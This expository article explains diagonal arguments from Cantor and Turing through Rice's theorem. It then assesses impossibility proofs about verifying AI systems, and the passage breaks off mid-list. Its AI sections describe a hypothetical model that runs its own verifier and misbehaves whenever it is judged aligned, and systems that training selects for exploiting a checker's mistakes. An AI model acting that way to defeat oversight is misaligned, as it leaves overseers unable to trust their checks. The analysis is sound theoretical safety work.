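# Diagonal constructions in undecidability and in impossibility proofs about agents

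## How a program can be built to contradict whatever predicts it

A diagonal construction is a method of proof that takes a procedure meant to list, describe or predict every object of a certain kind, and produces an object of that kind that the procedure misses or gets wrong. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to prove that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Kurt Gödel used it in 1931 to prove that any sensible formal system strong enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. Alan Turing used it in 1936 to prove that no computer program can answer certain questions about all other programs.

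Researchers later applied the construction to agents, meaning systems that choose, forecast or reason about themselves. They have used it to argue that no procedure can verify every AI system, that every forecaster fails on some sequence of events and, through the related Löb's theorem, that an agent relying on formal proof cannot fully trust its own proofs. Many of these arguments depend on a deliberately constructed program, question or opponent that runs the method under examination on itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Other impossibility results need no such case, and how much a result implies for systems people actually build depends a good deal on whether it needs one. The halting problem, the standard example about programs, shows every part of the construction clearly.

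### Programs, checkers and simulators

A program is a finite text of instructions, so it can be the input to another program, such as a compiler or virus scanner. Logicians often treat this text as a number. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) points out that this needs no elaborate code, because any text is already a number if its characters count as digits, as the letters A to F do in hexadecimal.

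The choice of programming language hardly matters. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer Turing described in a 1936 paper, can carry out every computable procedure, and ordinary programming languages can compute the same things. Oberhoff relies on the thesis to write a few lines of pseudocode where Gödel, working before there were computers, needed 46 definitions over four pages.

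A program running on some input either halts after finitely many steps or runs forever. A checker is a program that takes the text of another program and returns a verdict on whether that program has some property. The halting problem is to build a checker that returns the right verdict on whether a program halts, for every program and every input. Each pair of program and input is an instance of the problem.

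An obvious candidate is a simulator, a universal program that can run any other program from its text. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe how it decodes and simulates each operation the other program would have performed. The simulator reports that the other program halts if it does, but otherwise runs forever, so someone who has waited a week cannot tell whether the program is slow or will never halt.

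A simulator can still detect some programs that run forever by recording their past states, because a program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same loop forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, attribute the whole difficulty to programs that neither stop nor repeat. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not a sum of two primes. Its numbers keep growing, so it never repeats a state. It halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a halting checker would settle the conjecture.

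### The program that does the opposite

That example makes a halting checker look implausibly powerful, but it proves nothing. The proof is much shorter. Suppose somebody offers a checker, `halts`, which takes the text of any program (one that needs no input, for simplicity) and returns True if the program halts and False if it does not. Now write this program, P:

```
program P:
    if halts(P) is True:
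        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If `halts(P)` returns True, P takes the first branch and loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If it returns False, P takes the second branch and halts at once, so the answer is wrong again. The only other possibility is that `halts(P)` never returns. P then hangs on its first line, and `halts` has failed because it must return an answer for every program. Whatever code `halts` contains, it does not solve the halting problem.

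P is a pathological instance, meaning that it calls the method under test and does the opposite of what that method predicts. P is simple, and anyone who reads it and knows the output of `halts` can immediately work out what P will do. Only `halts` itself cannot predict P correctly, because P's behaviour depends on that prediction.

This version comes almost unchanged from a letter to *The Computer Journal* by the British computer scientist Strachey (1965). He called the result programmers' folklore and said he had never seen a proof in print. Turing had given him one on a train in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) supplied definitions and intermediate lemmas for the argument, and their theorem-proving program checked it.

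Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the proof, although textbooks often cite it as the source. Hamkins and Nenu found that even the word "halt" is absent from the paper, since Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. They trace the self-referential halting proof to a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the phrase "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved closely related problems undecidable (no program returns the correct verdict on every instance) and supplied nearly all the methods the proof needs.

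### Cantor's table

The name "diagonal" comes from Cantor's argument about sequences of 0s and 1s. Write the sequences on a supposedly complete list one under another, and look at the entries that run from the top left corner downwards:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
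| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new sequence flips each bold entry, so it differs from sequence 1 in place 1, from sequence 2 in place 2, and so on. It therefore appears nowhere on the infinite list.

Turing's 1936 proof applies the diagonal argument to programs. He asked whether a given program is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. If a program could check this, another program could use it to list the circle-free programs in order and print a new sequence by flipping the first digit of the first program's output, the second digit of the second program's output, and so on. This new program is itself circle-free, so it must be on the list. But its output differs from the nth program's output at the nth digit, so it can't be on the list. Hence no such checker exists.

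Halting can be represented by a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are program texts used as input, with a 1 where the row's program halts on the column's text and a 0 elsewhere. Hamkins and Nenu present the standard proof in this form. Their program q takes a program text p and asks the checker whether p halts on p. It then loops if the checker answers that p halts, and halts if the checker answers that p loops. If the checker is always right, row q is the diagonal with every entry flipped. In Cantor's proof the flipped diagonal is missing from the table, but q is a program, so the table already has a row for it. The entry where row q meets column q would have to be the opposite of itself, which means that no checker can fill in the table correctly.

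### How a program obtains its own text

Unlike q, P names itself in its first line. If this means that P's text contains a complete copy of itself plus more, then the text cannot be finite, and a sceptic could object that P does not exist. The program q avoids this objection because its text contains only the checker and a few instructions, and a user supplies q's text as the input.

P is also legitimate, because by Kleene's recursion theorem any program may include the instruction "obtain my own complete text". Such a program can be built from two parts, A and B, run in that order. Part A stores the text of part B in memory. Part B takes the text in memory, writes in front of it an instruction to store that text, and works with the result. Since the stored text is B's, the instruction that B writes is A, and the result is A followed by B, which is the program's complete text. Neither part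 has to contain the whole text. W. V. Quine's version of the liar paradox uses the same construction in English by putting the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", in quotation marks, in front of itself.

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* states formally that for every computable function h from programs to programs, there is a program n such that n and h(n) compute the same thing. If h turns a program text into "a program that prints this text", then n prints its own description. If h turns a text into "a program that runs the checker on this text and does the opposite", then n is P.

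Yanofsky also shows that the argument doesn't need the diagonal itself. It only needs to flip at least one entry from each sequence on the list, and the diagonal is the tidiest way to do this. He asks whether self-reference then really plays a role, and leaves the question open. For programs, this means that q need not receive its own exact text, as long as some input makes q call the checker on the run that q is carrying out.

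### Where the argument needs a response without a fixed point

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers Cantor's argument and its many relatives. In a 2006 commentary on the reprinted paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, he says he wanted to demystify Gödel's incompleteness theorem by deriving it from very simple algebra. Informally, the theorem concerns a table whose rows and columns have the same labels and whose cells hold answers. If every possible way of filling a row occurs in the table, then every rule for changing answers leaves at least one answer unchanged, which is called a fixed point of the rule. Lawvere writes that the diagonal argument is "just the contrapositive": if some rule changes every answer, then some possible row is missing from the table.

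Let f(r, c) be the answer in row r and column c of a table, and let α be a rule for changing answers. Form a new row g by setting g(c) = α(f(c, c)). If g were already in the table as row r, then f(r, r) = g(r) = α(f(r, r)), so α would leave the answer f(r, r) unchanged. When the answers are 0 and 1 and α swaps them, α leaves no answer unchanged, so g cannot be in the table.

A program that reads a prediction of its output falsifies every possible prediction exactly when its rule for responding leaves no prediction unchanged. Suppose a predictor (a procedure that forecasts what a program, agent or sequence will do) must announce the number that a program will print, and the program reads the announcement first. If the program prints the announced number plus one, every announcement is false. If it prints half the announced number, the announcement "0" is true and every other announcement is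 false. When only one answer is possible, every rule leaves it unchanged, and Yanofsky notes that Cantor's theorem fails in that case.

Allowing more answers than true and false does not by itself prevent the contradiction. One old reply to the liar paradox is that "this sentence is false" is neither true nor false but meaningless. The standard comeback is "this sentence is false or meaningless." Yanofsky models it with a rule that sends true to false, and sends both false and meaningless to true. This rule also has no fixed point, so the paradox returns.

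The diagonal argument does not rule out a universal simulator, because a program can run forever instead of returning a result. Let D be a program that takes a text x, simulates x running on x, and returns the result plus one. If D running on D returned a number, that number would have to equal itself plus one, which is impossible. Instead, D simulates D running on D, which simulates D running on D, and so on without end, so D never returns anything. Running forever is a fixed point of the rule, since "no result" plus one is still "no result". The simulator is right about D in the sense that it also runs forever. If the simulator were required to always stop and report a result, the contradiction would return.

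### The five conditions

The halting proof thus depends on five conditions. If any one is missing, the proof no longer rules out a correct checker, though another proof still might.

1. Access to the verdict. The instance can compute the checker's verdict on it, or otherwise learn it, before acting. Without access, a checker can be right about all programs that are too small to run it: a program confined to a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so a checker with somewhat more memory can simulate it, count steps, and conclude that it will never halt once the count exceeds the number of states.
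2. Self-reference. The instance can use its own complete description, or at least bring about a call to the checker that concerns the instance's own run. A program that can consult the checker only about other programs may do the opposite of every verdict it receives, and all those verdicts can still be true.
3. An opposing response with no fixed point. Whatever the verdict, the instance's reaction falsifies it. If some verdict stays true after the instance has reacted to it, the checker can return that one.
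4. A checker that must answer definitely. It has to return a verdict on every instance after finitely many steps. A checker that may reply "don't know", or go on running, can avoid ever being wrong, as the simulator does.
5. An instance inside the class that the claim covers. If the claim covers only programs in a language whose loops all run a number of times fixed in advance, every program in the class halts and a checker that always returns True is correct. P still exists, but it needs an unlimited loop and so lies outside the claim.

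The step-counting checker in the memory example is correct but impractical. A memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so nobody will ever see the checker finish on a long-running program.

### One checker at a time

To say that a checker is right about halting for every program is a worst-case claim, so a single counterexample refutes it. The undecidability proof shows that for every checker there is a program that it gets wrong. That program depends on the checker, and no one program defeats every checker. Any given program either halts or doesn't, so either a checker that always returns True or one that always returns False is right about it. No single program is therefore undecidable. Neither is any finite collection of programs, because some finite table lists the right verdicts, whether or not anyone knows which table it is.

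The owner of `halts` can therefore repair it by adding a line that returns the right verdict when the input is P. P still calls the old `halts`, so its behavior doesn't change and the new checker, `halts2`, handles it correctly. But another program, P2, can call `halts2` and do the opposite, and the same is true after every repair. Adding useless lines to such a program gives endlessly many variants, so each checker fails on infinitely many programs. The proof leaves open how large a share of all programs that is.

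Hamkins and Nenu take a less familiar example of the same order of quantifiers from Turing's definition of a computable number as one whose digits some program can print. Suppose one program prints 0.2222… and another prints 0.7777…, and a general adder is supposed to take any two such programs and print the digits of the sum. The adder has to decide whether the answer begins with 0 or with 1, which depends on whether a carry ever arrives from far to the right. Now suppose the second program obtains its own text and runs the adder on the pair while it prints its 7s. If the adder prints 0.9, the program switches to 8s, and the sum rises above 1. If the adder prints 1.0, the program switches to 0s, and the sum stays below 1. If the adder never decides, it prints nothing. For any two particular computable numbers, some program does print the digits of their sum, but no single adder works for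 all pairs.

### Reduction and Rice's theorem

Most undecidability proofs never write down an opposing program. They use a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another problem already known to be undecidable. Take the question whether a program will ever print the digit 0, and suppose that a checker `prints0` could always decide it. Given any program p and input x, write a new program t:

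```
program t:
    run p on x, with printing switched off
    print 0
```

If p halts on x, then t gets to its second line and prints 0. If p does not halt on x, t never prints anything. So `prints0(t)` is True exactly when p halts on x, and `prints0` could be used to decide halting. No program can decide halting, so `prints0` cannot exist. This proof does not require t to call a checker or contradict its prediction.

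Turing reached this result by a longer argument. He assumed that a checker `prints0` existed and, for any program p, formed variants in which another symbol replaces the first 0, the first two 0s, the first three, and so on. A helper program calls `prints0` on each variant in turn and prints a 0 only if it finds a variant that never prints one. Applying `prints0` to the helper therefore reveals whether p prints infinitely many 0s. Together with the same test for 1s, this decides whether p is circle-free, but Turing had already shown that no program can decide that. The helper calls the checker without contradicting it.

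Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends the undecidability of halting to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. To prove it, suppose that a program that only loops forever lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and pick some program b that has it. For any program p and input x, write a program that runs p on x and then behaves exactly like b. The new program has the property if p halts on x and lacks it otherwise, so a checker for the property would decide halting.

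The theorem does not apply to many useful questions about programs. Whether a program's text contains a loop depends only on the text, so a simple search can answer it. Whether a program halts within a thousand steps depends on how it computes as well as what it computes, and running it for a thousand steps gives the answer.

Yanofsky instead proves Rice's theorem by constructing a program that contradicts the supposed checker. Let a be a program that has the property and b a program that lacks it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs the checker on it, and then behaves like b if the verdict is "has the property" and like a if the verdict is "lacks it". The other proof of the theorem does not use such a program.

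The second proof still depends on the pathological instance, because it uses the halting theorem, whose proof uses P. P reappears when we look for a specific program on which `prints0` gives the wrong answer. Suppose `halts` is built from `prints0` as above, and P is the program that does the opposite of what this `halts` predicts. Then `prints0` fails on the program "run P, then print 0". P runs `halts` on itself, which calls `prints0` on exactly that text. If `prints0` returns True, P loops and no 0 appears. If it returns False, P stops and a 0 appears.

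Reductions of this kind also prove the undecidability of problems that do not mention programs, such as whether certain equations have whole-number solutions or whether a set of tiles can cover the plane. In a passage that Hamkins and Nenu quote, the mathematician Roger Penrose describes the central step in both cases as coding the action of any Turing machine into an equation or a set of tiles. Tiles do not call a checker as an opposing program does, but an undecidability proof of this kind still gets its contradiction from the halting problem. The set of tiles that it produces as a counterexample to a given tiling checker encodes an opposing program.

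Rice's theorem also rules out a natural repair, in which the checker skips any program that contains a copy of the checker. A text search finds literal copies, but a program can compute the same verdicts with differently written code. No checker can decide in general whether a piece of code does this, because that is a question about what the code computes. To keep programs from obtaining the verdict, one has to limit what they can run, as the memory limit does.

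## Proofs that no checker can verify every AI system

Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide, for every program, whether that program will do a given harmful thing. Several authors have proved versions of this for computer viruses, dangerous AI systems and misaligned AI systems, which do not do what their makers intend. Some of these proofs build a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts, while others use a reduction. The proofs also differ in whether a developer would ever encounter the program on which the checker fails.

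### A virus that consults the detector

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. To show that no detector can recognise every virus, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a perfect detector D existed and wrote a virus that consults it. Without its less important parts, the virus looks like this:

```
program CV:
    if D(CV) is False:
        infect another program
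    carry on as normal
```

If D returns True, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns False, CV infects another program, so it is a virus. The proof uses all five conditions: CV can run D, CV can refer to its own text, CV's response makes either verdict false, D must return a verdict on every program, and CV is itself a program.

The argument is sound if a virus is a program that actually infects something when it runs. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), defines a virus as a program that "can" infect others. If that only means containing a working infection routine, then returning True for CV is correct and the contradiction disappears. Either definition also covers harmless programs, such as Cohen's example of a compiler that compiles its next version, so even a perfect virus detector would not separate harmful programs from harmless ones.

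Cohen used the same method on pairs of programs. Two variants of a virus, P1 and P2, each run a checker that is supposed to decide whether they behave alike. If it returns True, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they differ. If it returns False, neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always tell whether a mutated virus still does the same thing as the original.

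Cohen noted that any particular virus can still be caught by some rule. His sample virus, for example, always begins with the line 1234567, which a scanner can look for. An attacker who knows the rule can change the line to 123456, which is much easier than building a detector into the virus. Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) likewise recommends redefining the problem so that methods that work well in practice count as solutions.

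An opponent chooses which programs reach a virus detector, so CV could in principle be among them. The detector's owner can still limit what those programs can do. Cohen pointed out in a 1987 article that a system that can only display files cannot be infected, however cleverly somebody writes the files. However, nobody can use such a system to develop software.

### Harm and alignment by reduction

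Alfonseca and co-authors (2021) asked whether people could contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, by recognising in advance that it would harm someone. They concluded that no procedure can always do so. Their proof doesn't require the system to outwit its guards. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe it as a reduction from the halting problem, and Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, class it as a corollary of Rice's theorem. A reduction of this kind follows the pattern of the one about printing a 0. For any program p and input x, it forms a program t that runs p on x in isolation from the outside world and then harms someone. Program t does harm exactly if p halts on x, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Without the isolation,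 p might do harm itself, and t would be harmful even if p never halted. The proof therefore assumes that an arbitrary program can be run in isolation. It rules out a checker that recognises every harmful program beforehand, but it doesn't show that an isolated system will get out.

The reduction does not depend on intelligence either. Program t can be a few lines long, and the theorem applies to simple scripts as well as superintelligent systems. Of the five conditions, the reduction directly uses only the requirement that the checker answer and the inclusion of t in the class. It relies on the other three through the halting theorem. A developer would encounter a bad instance only if the system's harmful act depended on a computation whose outcome the checker could not determine, and nobody has a reason to build such a system on purpose. The same reasoning works for any property of what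 a program computes. Majumdar (2026) uses it in *The Relativity of AGI* to argue that no procedure can certify that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Melo and colleagues apply it to alignment. They set aside the problem of stating what people want and assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that returns True if a given output is acceptable for a given input. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. As intuition, they describe a model that runs the supposed verifier on its own code and gives an unacceptable answer to at least one input if the verifier classifies it as aligned. That model meets all five conditions, as Cohen's virus does.

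The formal proof is a reduction from the halting problem, and as written it has a gap. It requires the new program to compute something without the property if p does not halt, but a program that has to finish running p first would then run forever and return nothing. The proof must therefore specify whether a system that never answers counts as aligned. If it does not, the new program should run p on x and then behave acceptably; if it does, the program should run p on x and then give an unacceptable answer. In both cases, deciding whether the new program is aligned would also decide whether p halts, so the theorem still holds.

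### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues argue that aligned systems are still possible, because the theorem is about arbitrary systems. They propose that developers stop trying to verify arbitrary systems and instead start with a finite set of components proved to be aligned, and operations for combining them that are proved to preserve alignment. Every system built from these in finitely many steps is then aligned too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

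They also want every system to halt. A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations for each input. An agent that calls a network repeatedly until the network outputs a stop signal may run forever, so they propose a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

According to the paper, guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. That is not quite right, as this program shows, where p and x are again any program and input:

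```
program m(n):
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has halted, return an unacceptable answer
    otherwise, return an acceptable answer
```

Program m halts on every input, and it is aligned if and only if p never halts on x. So alignment is undecidable even for programs that always halt, as long as their inputs can be arbitrarily long. The claim that it is decidable for such programs becomes true if inputs have a maximum length, as the paper's main example assumes, because someone can then test every input and consult the judge each time. Real systems have such a limit, so a developer can meet this requirement.

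Checking every input by brute force would then take too long, since a message of 100 characters at 8 bits each can take 2^800 forms, a number with 241 digits. Better methods exist for many networks, but Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that no method is fast on all of them unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Yao's construction takes a logical formula and builds a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is safe everywhere if and only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast general test for that. No system in this proof consults a checker or acts against it. The proof is a sound worst-case result about a class in which every system halts, and its hard instances are systems that contain difficult logic puzzles.

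Melo and colleagues have a simpler proposal, which is to put a filter after the network instead of verifying it. The filter runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. If the network halts and the judge is right, the combined system is aligned whatever the network does, even if the network is the model that consults its verifier and misbehaves.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that considering only finite systems that halt does not solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's proof represents a machine's run as a grid of times and memory cells and describes that grid with a logical sentence. Some finite structure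 satisfies the sentence exactly if the machine halts. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that one can decide whether a property holds in one fixed finite configuration of hardware, but he argues that an AGI needs a guarantee across all finite configurations because it might modify itself into any of them.

This objection applies only when configurations can be arbitrarily large. If the developer caps memory, only finitely many configurations are left, and checking all of them is a finite task, though usually one too long to complete in practice. The instances on which a checker fails are spread over ever larger machines, so someone who deploys a system on particular machines will not meet most of them.

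Gumbau Mezquita derives a three-way trade-off from these results. No verifier can be at once sound (it certifies only safe systems), complete (it certifies every safe system) and tractable (its running time grows moderately with the size of the problem). For a fixed environment, the claim assumes that P differs from PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory have no fast solution. For all environments together, it follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The trade-off is a worst-case claim about verifiers that must handle every specification in a very expressive logical language, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that many individual specifications may be easy. His chess example blurs this distinction by presenting the ordinary 8×8 board as intractable, although the hardness theorem he mentions is about how the effort grows on N×N boards as N increases.

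A developer can give up completeness and accept a checker that rejects some safe actions. Proof-carrying code, one of the containment methods that Gumbau Mezquita lists, does this by making the system attach a formal proof of safety to each action, which a simple program can check quickly. The system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find. This is a real limitation, but the developer has a checked proof of safety for every action the system takes.

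### Systems that modify themselves

The more original part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that rewrite their own code. He represents self-modification by an update rule, a program that takes the text of the current system and returns the text of the next one. He assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what the current system computes, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe. The rule must keep such a program unsafe and make at least one safe system unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe.

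The proof is short and correct. Whether a program has the same status as its successor depends only on what the program computes, and the assumptions ensure that some programs have the same status as their successors and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies. Like the other reductions, the proof uses the opposing program only through the halting theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita then states a corollary: even if a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe, so only systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, "safe" means returning a result on every input, and the update rule produces a program that behaves like the old one on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, and a checker that always returns "unsafe"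 is always correct. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current system is safe, which the corollary assumes we know.

For some other update rules the conclusion is true. Suppose that the successor ignores its input, searches for a number on which the old system returns 0, and runs forever if there is none. Let the old system return 0 on input n if p halts on x within n steps, and 1 otherwise. The old system always returns a result, so we know that it is safe, but its successor is safe exactly if p halts on x. So no algorithm can predict the consequences of this update rule in every case. But a rule that may rewrite the network inside a filter, and never the filter, the judge or the step limit, can change the system's behaviour indefinitely while every version stays aligned. Gumbau Mezquita concedes something similar, that restricting the permitted modifications can take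 a system outside the theorem but makes it somewhat less able to improve.

His argument about supervision has a similar problem. He considers a tower in which one AGI checks another, a third checks the second, and so on, and concludes that the top of the tower always lacks a certificate. The argument assumes that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must keep modifying itself, but a fixed program can check proofs without either property. The paper requires generality on the grounds that a verifier that finishes in finite time can only look at the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. This is true of testing, but a verifier can also read the program's text. If the last step of a program forces its output to lie between 0 and 1, the verifier can establish this for all inputs without testing any.

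Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing alone is sound. For any schedule of finite test sets, and any verifier that certifies whatever passes them, there is a sequence of unsafe systems, one for each stage, that the verifier certifies. Each system behaves well on the current test inputs and badly on all others. He calls the construction diagonal, but it requires less than the halting proof does, since the systems never use their own descriptions or the verifier's verdict. The construction only requires that the test inputs be known in advance. If a developer draws the tests at random after fixing the system, the system cannot be built around them, and a long run of passes is good evidence that failures are rare, but not evidence that there are none.

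In these theorems, "AGI" means a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. Neither requirement is about competence. An interpreter for a simple programming language meets the first, and a network with a fixed input size and a step limit fails it even if it outperforms people at most work.

### Techniques that change the system

Developers usually try to change a system until it is safe instead of judging it. Yao's paper includes a theorem that for any countable list of alignment techniques, there is a policy (a rule that maps inputs to actions) that none of them aligns. A technique here is an algorithm that takes a policy and returns a modified one. Since there are only countably many algorithms, the theorem would cover every technique that anyone could program.

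Yao's proof defines a policy π* whose input consists of a number i and some data. π* applies technique i to a policy already known to be safe and works out what the resulting policy would do with the data. It then acts unsafely if that action would be safe, and safely if it would be unsafe. Yao concludes that applying technique k to π* must leave it unsafe on inputs beginning with k.

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof uses a policy π* that opposes what the technique outputs when given the *safe* policy, but the theorem is about what the technique outputs when given π*. A technique that discards whatever policy it receives and returns the known safe one turns every policy, including π*, into a safe policy.

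In the halting proof, the program acts after the checker returns its verdict, so it can falsify the verdict. An alignment technique acts after the policy is complete, so it can replace any response in the policy. The third condition, that each verdict has an opposing response that defeats it, has no counterpart for alignment techniques.

Excluding techniques that destroy a policy's usefulness is not enough to repair the theorem. Yao's separate theorem about hidden backdoors has a similar restriction, covering only transformations that preserve capability. But the filter of Melo and colleagues leaves every acceptable output unchanged and still aligns every policy that halts, as long as a program can compute which outputs are harmful. Any repaired version would have to rule out such a program. The difficulty would then lie in specifying harm, and the diagonal construction would contribute nothing.

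### Systems found by search

The valid impossibility theorems are about checkers that must give the right verdict on every system in a very large class. A developer needs only one useful system and a good reason to think it is safe. If the checker returns "don't know" for a candidate, the developer can discard it and try another. The developer also doesn't have to deploy the program that the proof constructs to contradict the checker.

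The advice to choose a system that you can check works best for software that people write, because an author can keep a program simple enough to reason about. The strongest objection is that nobody writes a trained system in this sense. A developer picks an architecture, training data and a measure of success, and an optimisation procedure then searches for settings of the network's numerical weights that score well. Nothing in this search favours systems whose safety is easy to prove, so the developer may have no way of following the advice.

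Yao starts from the related observation that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules a task requires. He infers that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction, since teaching a system to be safe would require examples that cover every rule. This inference goes too far, because people recognise many unacceptable actions without a complete list of rules, and learned systems often handle cases that were not among their examples. Yao's observation does count against the proposal of Melo and colleagues, which needs a judge that is computable and correct. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

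Building a system from proved components does not get around this, because combining aligned components does not always produce an aligned system. Combining components does preserve halting, since a stack of layers that each halt will also halt. But suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 1. A component that adds 1 passes, but two in a row add 2 and fail. Somebody has to prove that each way of combining parts preserves the property, and knowing that a layer multiplies matrices correctly doesn't tell us whether the trained network gives dangerous advice.

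Search can also produce systems that defeat the checker without anyone intending it. If a developer trains many systems and keeps those that pass an imperfect checker, selection favours systems that happen to exploit the checker's mistakes. No system has to run the checker or possess its own description, because selection passes on the information about the checker. Cohen dismissed the worry that a virus might arise spontaneously by comparing it to monkeys typing at keyboards, but that comparison fits random text, not a process that keeps whatever scores well. A checker that certifies a system only when it has found a valid proof avoids this problem, since whatever passes is safe however it came about. However, the search may then never find a useful system that passes, and the theorems do not establish how likely this is.

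Yao also argues that worst-case guarantees are needed because a capable system, or an opponent using one, will look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers every *input* the deployed system may meet, but not to want a checker that works on every *system*. Undecidability rules out such a checker only when inputs or running time have no limit. Verifying a single trained network of realistic size still requires checking an astronomical number of inputs or finding a proof that makes this unnecessary.

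The restriction is hardest to maintain when the system writes and runs its own programs. Even if the developer chose the agent carefully, the agent can write any program at all. A step limit ensures that these programs halt, but they can still do harm. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to apply the restriction to every program the agent runs, for example by checking each action against a fixed list of permitted ones. The agent then can't do useful work that requires actions outside the list.

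## Proofs that an accurate AI system must fail on some question

The halting proof does not rule out a checker that may reply "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that there are still programs that such a checker cannot classify but people who trust it can. Related papers conclude that every language model must give false answers to infinitely many questions. How much this matters depends on how often people ask those questions.

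### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that receives instances of a task and either answers or abstains. They call it accurate if every answer it gives is correct. A randomized system is accurate only if every answer it could give is correct. A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons and whether or not they are right. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

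Under this definition of human-level reasoning, a single missed instance disqualifies a system, even if it outperforms people on everything else. But one success in a billion runs counts as solving an instance.

The theorem is that an accurate system that some people trust does not have human-level reasoning. The main task in the paper is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. For a system A that always returns something, the difficult program is this:

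```
program Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) is "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

Like the program P that defeats the halting checker, Gödel_program makes either definite verdict from A false. An accurate A must therefore abstain, in which case the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude from this that Gödel_program is well-behaved, but A cannot return that verdict without making it false.

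To cover systems that might run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a longer version that never runs A. Its inputs are a program Q and a record that supposedly lists every step A took while examining Q. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", the longer version runs Q on the same two inputs and returns Q's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. When A is accurate, the longer version always halts, because it runs Q only if A has correctly certified that Q halts on every input. If A certified the longer version itself, someone could run it on its own text and the record of that certification. Its output would then have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible for a program that halts, so an accurate A never certifies it.

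The same argument covers randomized systems. If A had any chance of certifying the program, some possible run would certify it, and the record of that run would produce the contradiction. The chance must be zero, so running A many times doesn't help.

Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for every A, accurate or not, which is too strong. If A calls every program well-behaved, it will certify this one too. The program then keeps running itself on the same input forever, so it never produces an output that could cause a contradiction. The theorem still holds because it assumes that A is accurate.

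The argument also applies to finite problems that a system could solve by brute force. Consider a program that halts as soon as A predicts that it won't halt within T steps, and otherwise loops forever. If A makes that prediction well before step T, the program halts in time and the prediction is false. An accurate A must therefore abstain or use almost T steps. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt within T steps, whether T is a thousand or a trillion. A can still answer correctly if it takes more than T steps, because the program then halts too late to make the prediction false.

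### Calibrated systems

Perfect accuracy is a high standard, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems. A forecaster is usually called calibrated if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Their definition instead applies to each program separately. If the system answers "halts" on a nonzero fraction p of its runs, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt". For a program that halts and uses no randomness, a calibrated system must therefore answer "halts" on at least 75% of runs or on none.

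The program that defeats such a system runs it on the program's own text again and again, and compares the frequency of the answer "halts" with that of heads from a fair coin. A statistical procedure decides which is more frequent, and when the frequencies differ it is wrong at most 1% of the time. If "halts" is more frequent, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. The system has four options:

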